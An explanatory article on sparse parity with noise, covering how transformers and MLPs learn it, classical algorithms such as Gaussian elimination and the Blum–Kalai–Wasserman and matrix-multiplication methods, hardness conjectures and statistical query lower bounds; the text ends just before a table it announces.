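# Sparse parity with noise as a test of what transformers can learn

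## What is sparse parity with noise, and what does it test?

Sparse parity with noise is a problem from machine learning theory. A learner receives strings of random bits, each labeled 0 or 1. The label depends on the bits at a few positions, which are the same for every string. Before noise is added, the label is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 if an even number are. Noise then flips some of the labels, and the learner has to find the relevant positions from the examples alone. Researchers now also use the problem to study how neural networks train, including transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, because they know the right answer exactly and can make it harder to find in small steps.

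Suppose the strings have six bits and the label depends on positions 2 and 5.

| String | Bits at positions 2 and 5 | True label | Label the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010110 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111100 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 001011 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 (flipped) |
| 100100 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110001 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

The learner sees only the first and last columns and has fifteen possible pairs of positions to consider. In these five rows, the parity of positions 3 and 6 matches every observed label, while the parity of the true pair matches only four because noise flipped one label. The wrong pair therefore looks better than the right one. More rows would correct this, because the true pair would keep matching every unflipped label, while positions 3 and 6 would match only about half of all labels.

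### The general definition

Let n be the number of input bits, S the set of relevant positions and k the size of S, with k much smaller than n. Each bit of the input string x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The true label is the sum of the bits x_i over the positions i in S, modulo 2. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a paper on how networks come to generalise, uses n = 40 and k = 3, which gives 9,880 possible choices of S.

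Theorists often write +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, which turns the sum into a product. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, define the parity χ_S(x) as the product of the x_i over S, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. This is the same function, but averages are easier to handle because the average of the product of two ±1 quantities is their correlation, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time.

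Without the limit on k, the problem is called learning parity with noise (LPN). It has two sparse versions, and *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) covers both. Learning sparse parities with noise (LSPN) is the problem defined above, with few relevant positions. In sparse LPN, the input strings contain few 1s instead.

### Noise on the labels and noise on the bits

Label noise flips each label with probability η below one half, independently of the string. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman use this model in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. The observed label agrees with the true one with probability 1−η and disagrees with probability η, so their correlation is (1−η) − η = 1−2η.

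Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, leave the labels alone and corrupt the inputs. They draw a clean string x, compute its label, flip each bit with probability p, and give the learner the noisy string z together with the label of the clean one. For parity this feature noise amounts to label noise at a higher rate. In ±1 notation z_i = x_i·e_i, where e_i is −1 if bit i flipped and +1 if it did not. Multiplying over S shows that the label χ_S(x) equals χ_S(z) times the product of the k values e_i. Each e_i averages 1−2p, and the flips are independent, so their product averages (1−2p)^k. Label noise at rate η leaves a correlation of 1−2η, and therefore

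1−2η = (1−2p)^k.

With k = 4 and p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096, which gives η ≈ 0.295. With k = 8, the same p gives η ≈ 0.416, close to the 0.5 of pure guessing. Flips outside S don't affect η because the parity doesn't depend on those bits.

The conversion requires uniformly random inputs. Flipping bits of a uniformly random string yields another uniformly random string, whichever bits are flipped, so z contains no information about the flips. If some position were nearly always 1, a 0 there would probably be the result of a flip, and the noise would no longer be independent of what the learner sees.

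Noise makes the problem hard. Without it, every example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown membership of S, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) adds noise to its parity task for this reason. Elimination adds examples together, which also combines their errors. Blum and colleagues show, by the same algebra as the conversion above, that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1−2η)^s. At η = 0.25, a sum of ten labels is correct about 50.05% of the time.

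### Why a nearly right guess earns nothing

For two different sets S and T, the product χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) reduces to the product of the bits whose indices are in exactly one of the sets, because x_i² = 1. There is at least one such bit, and the bits are independent and each average zero, so the product also averages zero.

Parities of different subsets are thus uncorrelated, however much the subsets overlap. In the six-bit example, the guess {2, 3} has one of the two positions right, but it gives the correct label only when bits 3 and 5 agree, which is half the time and no better than a coin flip. Under most other rules, a partly correct guess does better than chance. If the label were the majority vote of five hidden bits, for example, a learner who knew one of them could predict the label on about 69% of strings.

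On uniform inputs, a rule must use all k bits of S to predict the label better than chance, whether or not the rule is itself a parity. If it ignores one of those bits, flipping that bit changes the true label but not the rule's output, so the rule is right on exactly one string in each such pair. A function's Fourier coefficient for a subset of the bits is its correlation with the parity of that subset, and the noisy label has only one nonzero coefficient, 1−2η at S. Sparse parity therefore tests whether a learning method can find a small group of inputs that carry information about the label only when taken together.

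### What the networks can represent, and how they train

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. A transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens, here one per bit. Its distinctive operation is attention, which gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. Each position's influence on the average depends on its content and location. A transformer layer usually computes several such averages in parallel, using separate attention heads, and feeds the result to a small MLP.

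Gradient descent is the standard way to set the weights. It starts from random values and repeats the same step many times. Each step takes a batch of B examples and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the average error over the batch. The step then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

Representing a sparse parity takes very little of this machinery. An MLP with one hidden layer of k units can do it, and Barak and colleagues point out that a single unit is enough if its nonlinear function is a sine wave. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an explicit construction for transformers. Attention spreads its weight almost evenly over the positions in S and puts almost none elsewhere, so its output encodes how many of the relevant bits are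 1. The MLP that follows then only has to classify k+1 possible counts as odd or even.

The MLP matters in that construction, because Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that one layer of attention without an MLP needs exactly k heads for k-bit parity, even with unlimited numerical precision. Their lower bound uses a cancellation like the one in the previous section. With fewer than k heads, every term in the expression that decides the output omits at least one of the k bits, so its product with the parity averages to zero.

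Either way, the requirement is small compared with the networks used in experiments. For k = 3, *Two Speeds of Learning* uses an MLP with 1,000 hidden units and a one-layer transformer with 128 heads followed by an MLP. Networks of this size can represent a three-bit parity, so when one fails to learn it, training has not found the right weights.

It also matters whether the network trains on fresh data or a fixed training set. With fresh data, every batch consists of newly drawn strings, so memorizing old examples barely helps when n is large. Barak and colleagues use fresh data in most of their experiments. With a fixed training set, the network trains on the same examples repeatedly and can memorize each one, including any flipped labels.

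### How to read a result

A training run can end in several ways that are rarely distinguishable from a single accuracy figure. The table lists the typical signs of each when the training labels have noise at rate η.

| Outcome | Accuracy on the noisy training labels | Accuracy on new, noise-free examples | Single-bit flips that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the hidden rule | about 1−η | 100% | every flip in S, none outside it |
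| Memorisation | up to 100% | about 50% | flips at positions all over the string |
| No learning | about 50% | about 50% | few, or no stable pattern |
| Shortcut | as high as the easier rule allows | above 50% only if the easier rule still holds there | flips at the positions the easier rule uses |

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, shows three of these clearly. Paren trained a transformer on noise-free parities of 9 bits out of 18, which is not sparse, but the signs are the same. With 2,400 training examples, the model reached 99.3% accuracy on the training set and 53.7% on new strings, so it had memorised the examples. With 80,000 examples and the same 10,000 training steps, it reached 50.6% and 50.1%, so it had not learned even its training data. Given ten times as many steps on a training set of that size, it scored 100% on both. A finding of "no learning" therefore applies only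 to the training budget used. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 steps, accuracy on new strings averaged 75.7% over at least five runs. Because parity gives no partial credit, that average may well mix runs that found the rule with runs that did not.

Memorisation can also be temporary. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that networks on small arithmetic tasks sometimes jump from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after they have fitted the training set. Barak and colleagues saw the same delayed jump on sparse parity with small training sets.

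Label noise makes training accuracy more informative, because a network that has learned only the rule will disagree with the flipped labels. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) used n = 40, k = 4 and 30,000 training examples. They flipped a fraction η of the training labels, between 5% and 20%, and kept the validation labels clean. Their transformers settled at a training accuracy of 1−η and reached perfect validation accuracy. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time, reached 100% training accuracy but stayed near 50% in validation.

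A training accuracy above 1−η shows that the network has memorized some of the flipped labels, but it may still have learned the rule. Only its accuracy on new examples can show whether it has. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) with 35% of the training labels corrupted. Without any restraint on the weights, the networks fitted the corrupted labels and still answered new sums almost perfectly.

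If the test labels are also noisy, the best attainable accuracy is 1−η, where η is the flip rate. *TESLA* (2026) reports parity experiments with MLPs that use an adjustable sine-based nonlinearity. Their accuracy is close to this limit, at about 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% for flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. A network that is right on a fraction *a* of noise-free examples will score *a*(1−η) + (1−*a*)η on noisy ones, so its noise-free accuracy can be calculated from its noisy score. One of the *TESLA* networks scored 65.5% on 24-bit strings with 30% noise, which corresponds to about 89% without noise.

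Feature noise limits accuracy in the same way, with η given by the conversion formula. For k = 4 and p = 0.1, no rule can score above about 70.5% on noisy strings. For many functions other than parity, the best rule for noisy inputs may also differ from the rule that produced the labels, so a network can score as well as possible on noisy data after learning the wrong function. Peters and colleagues therefore test on clean strings. In their parity experiments with n = 20 and k = 4, they count a run as a success only if it reaches at least 95% noise-free accuracy.

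The last check measures how often the network's output changes when one bit of a random string is flipped. A function's sensitivity is the expected number of positions where a flip changes the output. It is k for a k-bit parity and about 20 for a random function on 40 bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that overfitted LSTMs computed functions far more sensitive than the target. A parity of the wrong four bits has the same sensitivity as a parity of the right four, so the check has to measure each position separately.

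On uniform inputs, flipping single bits reveals little that a very high noise-free accuracy doesn't already show. A network that errs on a fraction ε of strings is right on both a string and its one-flip neighbour at least 1−2ε of the time, so its output must change for nearly every flip in S and almost none outside. The flips become necessary when the data contain a shortcut. Plain sparse parity has none, because every rule that leaves out a relevant bit is at chance. The experimenter has to add one, as Paren does by placing short parities that match the label 60% of the time next to a longer one that always matches it. Paren describes such cues by their predictivity, the share of examples on which a cue matches the label, and their availability, how easily a network learns to use them. If the test strings contain the same cue, a network can score well above chance without finding the hidden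 rule, but flipping bits shows which positions its output depends on.

### Why researchers took up parity

Parity is easy to learn from clean data, but Blum and colleagues cited a proof that no efficient algorithm can learn it from averages over the data alone. Learning it from noisy examples is closely related to decoding random linear codes, an old problem in coding theory, and *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) still counts the noisy case among the longest-standing challenges in learning theory. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* describes how earlier work reduced other central problems to noisy sparse parity, including learning k-juntas, which are arbitrary functions of at most k of the input bits. A fast method for noisy sparse parity would therefore give fast methods for those problems too. Several cryptographic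 schemes rely on the belief that no such method exists.

Neural network researchers took up the problem after Edelman and colleagues got a surprising result training transformers on fresh batches with k = 3 and n = 10, 15 and 20. The error stayed at the level of guessing for a long time, then dropped abruptly to zero. Barak and colleagues studied this as a simple case of the sudden gains that larger models and longer training sometimes bring, in a setting small enough to analyse. The result was also puzzling because gradient descent only makes small local adjustments to the weights, while theory suggested that the problem required something close to an exhaustive search over subsets. Edelman and colleagues left open why gradient descent succeeds.

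## How hard is the problem for the best known algorithms?

A learner with unlimited computing time needs very few examples. With strings of n = 50 bits, k = 3 relevant positions and label noise η = 0.1, there are 19,600 subsets of three positions, and the learner can test them all. For each subset T, it multiplies each example's observed label by the parity χ_T(x), both written as ±1, and averages the products. The average tends to 1−2η = 0.8 for the true set S and to 0 for any other subset, because different parities are uncorrelated. The learner keeps the subset whose average exceeds 0.4.

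Hoeffding's inequality shows how many examples m are enough to make an error unlikely. For a sum of m independent terms, each between −1 and 1, the probability of exceeding the expected value by d or more is at most exp(−d²/2m), and the same bound holds for falling below it by d or more. An error requires some subset's sum to be off by at least d = 0.4m, which for any one subset has probability at most exp(−0.08m). The probability that this happens for at least one of the 19,600 subsets is at most the sum of their individual probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most 19,600·exp(−0.08m). At m = 180 this is about 1%.

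For general n, k and η, the threshold lies at half of 1−2η and the same steps give

m = 8·ln(C(n,k)/δ) / (1−2η)²,

where C(n,k) is the number of subsets and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Since C(n,k) is at most n^k, its logarithm is at most k·ln n, so the number of examples is of order k log n/(1−2η)². No method could do very much better. Picking one subset out of 19,600 takes about 14.3 bits of information, and a label with 10% noise carries at most 0.53 bits, so even an ideal learner needs about 27 examples.

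The number of subsets grows much faster than the number of examples. The table uses η = 0.1 and δ = 1%.

| n | k | Subsets to test | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | about 180 |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | about 210 |
| 50 | 6 | 15.9 million | about 265 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | about 730 |

For the problem in the last row, a computer that tested a billion subsets a second would need more than eight million years. Most experiments on neural networks use far smaller problems. The transformer experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues, for example, use n = 40 and k = 4, which gives 91,390 subsets, and a laptop can test them all almost instantly. Although problems this small are easy to solve by testing every subset, the experiments can still show whether training finds the hidden rule and how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem.

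### Gaussian elimination and a single flipped label

Without noise, Gaussian elimination finds S in roughly n³ steps, regardless of the size of S. It solves for n unknowns, s_1 to s_n, where s_i is 1 if position i is in S and 0 if not. Any n linearly independent examples determine all the unknowns. In the following example, n = 4 and S = {2, 4}.

| String | Left side of the equation | Clean label | Labels with one flip |
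|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | s₁ + s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | s₂ + s₃ | 1 | 1 |
| 0011 | s₃ + s₄ | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ | 0 | 1 |

Adding the second equation to the fourth leaves s₄, and adding the third to the fourth leaves s₂. With clean labels, both equal 1 and the remaining equations give s₁ = s₃ = 0, so the learner correctly reports {2, 4}. With the last label flipped, both equal 0 and the remaining equations give s₁ = s₃ = 1. The learner then reports {1, 3}, which satisfies all four equations but is wrong at every position. More examples would expose the error, because no subset would satisfy them all, but they wouldn't show which labels are false. The learner would still face the original problem of finding the subset that satisfies the most equations.

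One way to handle the noise is to draw n examples, solve for the parity as if every label were correct, and check the answer on a few hundred more examples. At η = 0.1 and n = 100, all the labels in a batch are correct with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Only about 29% of random batches contain n independent equations, so the expected number of attempts is about 130,000. An ordinary computer can do that in seconds or minutes. At n = 1,000, the chance that all the labels are correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the method is useless.

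The running time of repeated elimination depends on n and η but not on k, whereas the time needed to test every subset depends mainly on k. At n = 100 and k = 10 there are 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets, so repeated elimination is much faster. At n = 1,000 and k = 3 there are only 166 million, so testing them is faster. Instances are hard when n and k are both fairly large.

When noise is low, the two methods work better together. In *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, Chen, Shu and Zhou pick q positions at random and run elimination on those positions alone, which succeeds if they include all of S and the labels used are all clean. A larger q makes it more likely that S is included, but requires more clean labels. The chance that both conditions hold is about (q/n)^k·e^(−ηq), which is greatest at q = k/η, and the running time is about (ηn/k)^k, up to a constant factor inside the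 bracket. With n = 1,000, k = 10 and η = 0.04, the method uses 250 positions. They include S about once in 1.2 million draws and the labels are clean about once in 27,000, so the method needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ attempts, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁷ for plain elimination.

Even without noise, elimination needs about n examples, although S can be identified from on the order of k log n. Chen, Shu and Zhou know of no polynomial-time algorithm that works with far fewer than n clean examples when k = log n. So noise is not the only reason known efficient algorithms need more examples than it takes to determine S.

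### Adding fewer examples together

If the noise rate stays fixed as n grows, the chance of a clean batch shrinks exponentially. Elimination finds s₁ by adding examples until the combined string is a 1 followed by zeros. The sum of their labels then gives s₁, apart from errors. That sum typically includes about n/2 labels, and at n = 100 and η = 0.1 a sum of 50 labels has a correlation of only 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014 with the true value. Blum and colleagues found a better method for fixed noise rates, which works for parities of any size.

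Their algorithm reaches the same string by adding far fewer examples, because it draws many more than it needs and combines those that match. It divides each string into *a* blocks of *b* bits, so that n = ab, and draws a·2^b examples. It groups these by their last block, picks one example at random from each group, adds it to each of the others in the group, and discards it. Strings in the same group have the same last block, so their sums are zero there. The algorithm then repeats this for the next block to the left. After a−1 rounds it has at least 2^b strings that are zero outside the first block, each the sum of 2^(a−1) original examples. With a probability of about 63%, one of them is the target string.

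The label of that string has correlation (1−2η)^(2^(a−1)) with s₁. The algorithm repeats the procedure on new examples and takes a majority vote to find s₁, then shifts the strings cyclically to find the other bits of s. For n = 100, using four blocks of 25 bits requires about 134 million examples per run, and each final label combines only eight of them. At η = 0.1 the correlation is 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, and a few hundred runs are enough to determine each bit.

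More blocks mean fewer examples per run but weaker votes. Blum and colleagues balance the two by setting *a* to half of log₂ n, which gives a running time of 2^(O(n/log n)) and requires about as many examples. This is only slightly better than trying all 2^n parities. At n = 100, repeated elimination still takes less work when η = 0.1, but the block method takes less at higher noise. At η = 0.4, a batch of 100 is clean about once in 10²² draws, while the block method with three blocks needs on the order of 10¹⁷ examples per position. Lyubashevsky later adapted the method to use only polynomially many examples, but this raises the running time to 2^(O(n/log log n)).

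Later algorithms also search for small groups of examples with a known sum. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy $k$-XOR Problem* (2026) describes this search as the basis of many attacks on sparse LPN, the variant in which the input strings contain few 1s. For the sparse parities considered here, the block method's running time depends on n even when k is tiny. Chen, Shu and Zhou therefore guess k log k positions at random and run the method on only those positions. For any constant noise rate, this takes about (n/(k log k))^k steps, where the base of the power is smaller by a factor of log k than it is for testing subsets.

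### Splitting the hidden set in half

At constant noise, the largest known speedups for sparse parity come from fast matrix multiplication. Gregory Valiant gave the first such algorithm in 2012. Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen (2015), in *A Faster Subquadratic Algorithm for Finding Outlier Correlations*, achieved the same running time with a different method. Their method starts with Valiant's split-and-list transformation, which turns the search for one set of k positions into a search for two matching sets of k/2.

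Suppose k is even. The algorithm makes two lists, each with one column for every subset of k/2 positions. In the first list, the column for a subset A records χ_A(x) on each example. In the second, the column for a subset B records the observed label times χ_B(x). If A and B are the two halves of S, then χ_A·χ_B = χ_S, and their columns have a correlation of about 1−2η. All other pairs have correlations near zero. Each list has N = C(n, k/2) columns, which is of order n^(k/2). Comparing every column in one list with every column in the other would take N² comparisons, or about n^k, which is no faster than checking every set of k positions.

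To avoid this, the algorithm compares whole groups of columns at once. Summing a group could hide the one real correlation among many chance ones, so the algorithm first widens the gap between them. It replaces each column with products of p of its entries, which raises every correlation to the power p. With p = 4, a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.41, while a chance correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.0001. There are far too many products to use them all, so the algorithm takes a random sample. It then divides each list at random into groups of t columns, gives every column a random sign and adds up each group. Multiplying the two matrices of summed columns gives the correlation between every group in one list and every group in the other. If an entry is unusually large, its two groups probably contain A and B, so the algorithm compares the t² pairs of columns in those groups directly.

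If t is about N^(1/3), each list has N^(2/3) groups. The sample must also be about N^(2/3) products long for the signal to stand out, so the matrices are roughly square. Let ω be the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power for which two N × N matrices can be multiplied in about N^ω arithmetic operations. The main step then takes about N^(2ω/3) operations, and since N is about n^(k/2), the total is about n^(ωk/3). Karppa and colleagues prove this for all sufficiently large k. Their contribution was to use fast matrix multiplication in the compression step as well. Valiant's parity algorithm relies on Fourier analysis instead, and they ask whether it is a coincidence that both algorithms have ω/3 in the exponent.

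With schoolbook matrix multiplication, the exponent ω is 3 and the running time is n^k, the same as testing every subset. The entire speedup comes from multiplying matrices faster. Strassen's 1969 method lowers ω to 2.81, which gives a running time of about n^(0.94k). Decades of further work lowered ω to about 2.371, which gives n^(0.79k), usually rounded to n^(0.8k).

This figure changed in late 2026. OpenAI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November it released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI says it has formalized the November result in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Putting 9/4 into the bound of Karppa and colleagues gives n^(0.75k). Their bound assumes integer arithmetic, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that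 attains 9/4 in that setting. If ω is exactly 9/4, this method cannot get below n^(0.75k). Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, which would have given n^(0.67k).

At n = 1,000 and k = 10, lowering the exponent of n from 0.79k to 0.75k would divide the running time by about 16 if the constant factors were equal, but Pass describes the new algorithm's constants as enormous.

Noise also increases the running time more here than when testing subsets. The bound has the form n^((ω+ε)k/3) times a negative power of 1−2η, and this second factor grows as ε shrinks. With ω = 9/4 and ε = 0.1, the exponent of n is 0.78k and the second factor is (1−2η)^(−21.3), which is about 117 at η = 0.1 but about 8 × 10¹⁴ at η = 0.4. The algorithm also needs a lot of memory, since each list has more than 8 × 10¹² columns for n = 1,000 and k = 10.

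The algorithm also depends on random choices. Karppa, Kaski and colleagues (2016) removed them in *Explicit Correlation Amplifiers for Finding Outlier Correlations in Deterministic Subquadratic Time*, but their method lowers the exponent by less than five millionths of k.

### The conjecture that k must stay in the exponent

All these algorithms for sparse parity at constant noise still have running times of n raised to a power that grows with k. Many theorists believe that this is unavoidable. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) gives a strong form of the conjecture, which is that no algorithm with running time n^(o(k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than k, can reliably tell noisy sparse parity data from strings with purely random labels, even with unlimited examples. Lowering the exponent from 0.79k to 0.75k is compatible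 with the conjecture, but a running time of n^(√k) would refute it.

That paper states the conjecture for every k that grows more slowly than n, which is too broad. If k is about n/log n, there are only n^(o(k)) subsets, so trying them all is faster than the conjecture allows. The claim makes sense when k is much smaller, for example at most n^0.99. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025) lists as a major open problem whether the savings of Blum and colleagues carry over to sparse parities, with a running time of n^(k/log k). Such an algorithm would refute the conjecture even in this range when k grows with n.

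The conjecture is far from being proved, because a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for growing k would also prove that P and NP differ. A learner can quickly check how many labels a proposed subset matches, so if P equalled NP, it could also find the best subset quickly. The evidence for the conjecture is decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, along with proofs about restricted kinds of learner, especially those that use only averages over the data.

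The conjecture also bears on problems that reduce to noisy sparse parity, such as learning k-juntas. A k-junta can have up to 2^k nonzero Fourier coefficients, while a noisy parity has only one. Feldman and colleagues found a way to add noise that removes all but one of the coefficients, leaving a noisy parity that a parity algorithm can solve. Repeating this recovers the other coefficients. Because the reduction goes from juntas to parities, juntas could turn out to be easier. The best known algorithms do solve noise-free juntas faster, in about n^(0.6k) steps.

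Beretta proves that learning sparse parities with noise and learning probability distributions that depend on only k bits can each be reduced to the other. The two problems are equally hard up to factors polynomial in n and 2^k, if the noise rate is allowed to be as high as ½ − 2^(−O(k)). To turn a parity problem into a distribution problem, the learner keeps only the examples with one of the two labels. The remaining strings are not uniform because they favour one value of the hidden parity, so a method that learns their distribution will reveal S.

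*Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (Gopalan, Levin and Wieder, 2019) applies the same idea to checks for bias. Suppose a university wants to know whether a combination of a few attributes is over- or underrepresented among the students it admits, even though each attribute looks normal on its own. If the attributes are instead the input bits and label of a parity problem, the only such combinations are those that involve the label and all the positions in S. A general method for finding such combinations quickly would therefore solve noisy sparse parity quickly too.

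Cryptographers rely mostly on related problems. Many schemes use dense parities with noise rates near 1/√n, and some depend on the problem being hard at rates as low as (log² n)/n. Others use sparse LPN. Chen, Shu and Zhou describe a public-key system in which each string has only three 1s. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) gives faster algorithms for sparse LPN and treats sparse parity as a separate problem, in which the small hidden set makes recovery easier. A faster algorithm for parities of a few bits would not in itself break these schemes.

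### Limits on memory

Lower bounds for learners with little memory have been proved without unproved assumptions, and they hold even when the labels are clean. Ran Raz proved that a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to learn an arbitrary n-bit parity, as *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) recounts. Gaussian elimination stores about n equations of n bits each, or n² bits in total, so no method can use much less memory without needing far more data. At n = 1,000, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, and elimination uses about 125 kilobytes.

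Kol, Raz and Tal extended the result to sparse parities. The limit must weaken as k shrinks, because a learner can test subsets one at a time on fresh examples and remember only the current subset and a running count. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, this takes about 40 bits of memory and, with clean labels, at most about six billion examples, which is far from exponential in n.

Neural networks in parity experiments have far more memory than the threshold of n²/25 bits. At n = 40, the threshold is 64 bits, the size of two 32-bit weights, while the MLP in *Two Speeds of Learning* has more than 40,000 weights.

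## Why do learners that see only averages need about n^k steps?

Testing every subset, the simplest method in the previous section, uses the examples only to compute averages. Many other learning methods do the same. Theorists have proved that any method that uses only averages needs about n^k steps to learn a sparse parity, where a step means computing one term of one average.

### Statistical queries

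*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) replaces the learner's examples with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the whole distribution of examples. A statistical query consists of a function q(x, y) of a string and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The oracle may return any number within τ of the average of q over random, correctly labeled examples. The learner can use earlier answers to choose its next query. Kearns counts a learner as efficient if the number of queries, 1/τ and the time needed to evaluate q all grow at most polynomially with n.

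In practice a learner would replace the oracle with a batch of examples. The average of m values between −1 and 1 has a typical error of at most 1/√m, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, or 10,000 for τ = 0.01. Making many answers accurate at once takes only a logarithmic factor more examples. Boix-Adserà's *Average-case statistical query algorithms* gives about log(t/δ)/τ² examples for t queries and a failure probability of δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a learner that fixes 1,000 queries in advance can answer them all to within 0.01, with 99% probability, from a single set of about 244,000 examples.

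### How such a learner copes with label noise

Kearns introduced the model to find methods that survive label noise. The reason they do is easiest to see after splitting the query in two. With labels written as ±1, let

a(x) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] and b(x) = ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

Then q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x) for both values of y. The first term doesn't depend on the label, and the second measures how well the label correlates with b. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, credits this split to Bshouty and Feldman. Kearns's proof gets the same effect by separating the inputs where the label changes the query's value from those where it doesn't.

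Label noise leaves the average of a(x) unchanged and multiplies the average of y·b(x) by 1−2η. The learner can therefore estimate the two averages separately from noisy examples and divide the second by 1−2η. For example, suppose the label is the parity of bits 1 and 2, and q is 1 if those bits are equal and the label is −1, and 0 otherwise. Without noise, the average of q is 0, because equal bits always give the label +1. The average of a(x) is 0.25 and the average of y·b(x) is −0.25. With η = 0.1, the second average becomes −0.2, so the observed average of q is 0.05. Dividing −0.2 by 0.8 recovers −0.25, which brings the total back to 0.

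The division also magnifies the sampling error, so the learner needs 1/(1−2η)² times as many examples, which is about 1.6 times as many at η = 0.1 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4. If the learner doesn't know η, it can repeat the calculation for a range of closely spaced guesses and keep the hypothesis that agrees with the largest number of noisy labels.

Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can therefore also be learned efficiently from examples with noisy labels. Kearns used this to obtain noise-tolerant methods for several classes that had none, including axis-aligned rectangles in many dimensions. Nearly every class then known to be learnable from clean examples turned out to have a statistical query method, with parity the notable exception.

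### Counting uncorrelated functions

In *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994) showed that the statistical query (SQ) dimension of a class largely determines how many queries are needed to learn it. The SQ dimension is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in size. Reyzin uses a looser limit of 1/d, but the choice makes no difference for parities on uniform inputs, because any two different parities have a correlation of exactly zero. The SQ dimension is therefore the number of parities in the class, which is 2^n for all parities on n bits and C(n,k) for k-sparse parities. For fixed k, C(n,k) grows like n^k.

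Blum, Furst and colleagues proved that a learner whose tolerances are all at least d^(−1/3) needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to do noticeably better than guessing. Conversely, d queries with a small enough tolerance are always enough to do so, because the learner can ask for the target's correlation with each of the d functions in turn. For sparse parities, this means testing every subset, and any tolerance below ½ is small enough.

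### The proof for sparse parity

Because parities are exactly uncorrelated, they allow a shorter proof than the general theorem, with a better constant. Suppose the labels are clean, so that y = χ_S(x), and split the query as before. Its true average is

(average of a) + b̂(S),

where b̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of b at S, meaning its correlation with the parity of S. The average of a is the same whatever S is, so the answer depends on S only through b̂(S).

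A function b with values between −1 and 1 can't have large Fourier coefficients at many subsets. We can write b as the sum of b̂(T)·χ_T over all subsets T. If we square this sum and average over x, the products of two different parities average to zero, leaving the sum of the squares b̂(T)². This equals the average of b², which is at most 1. So at most 1/τ² coefficients can be larger than τ in size, because otherwise their squares would add up to more than 1.

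A query can still test several subsets at once. The function

b(x) = ½(x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ − x₂x₄)

always equals +1 or −1, and it has coefficients of size ½ at four different pairs. A learner looking for a hidden pair can ask for the average of y·b(x). The result is ½ or −½ if S is one of these four pairs and 0 if it is any other. But testing one pair by itself would give a signal of 1. Halving the signal means that the learner needs about four times as many examples to tell it from 0, which cancels the saving.

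The oracle can now hide S from the learner by returning the average of a whenever b̂(S) is at most τ in absolute value, as if the coefficient were zero. This answer is within the tolerance, and it lets the learner rule out only the subsets with larger coefficients, of which there are at most 1/τ². Adapting the queries to earlier answers doesn't help, since these answers are the same for every S that remains possible.

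After t queries, the learner has ruled out at most t/τ² subsets. If two or more remain, the answers fit each of them, and a hypothesis that is nearly always right for one is right only about half the time for another. The learner therefore needs at least (C(n,k) − 1)·τ² queries.

For n = 100 and k = 5, there are 75,287,520 subsets. At a tolerance of τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of them, so the learner needs at least 7,529 queries. Reyzin's version of the general theorem, (dτ² − 1)/2, gives a minimum about half as large. The table shows how the minimum changes with the tolerance.

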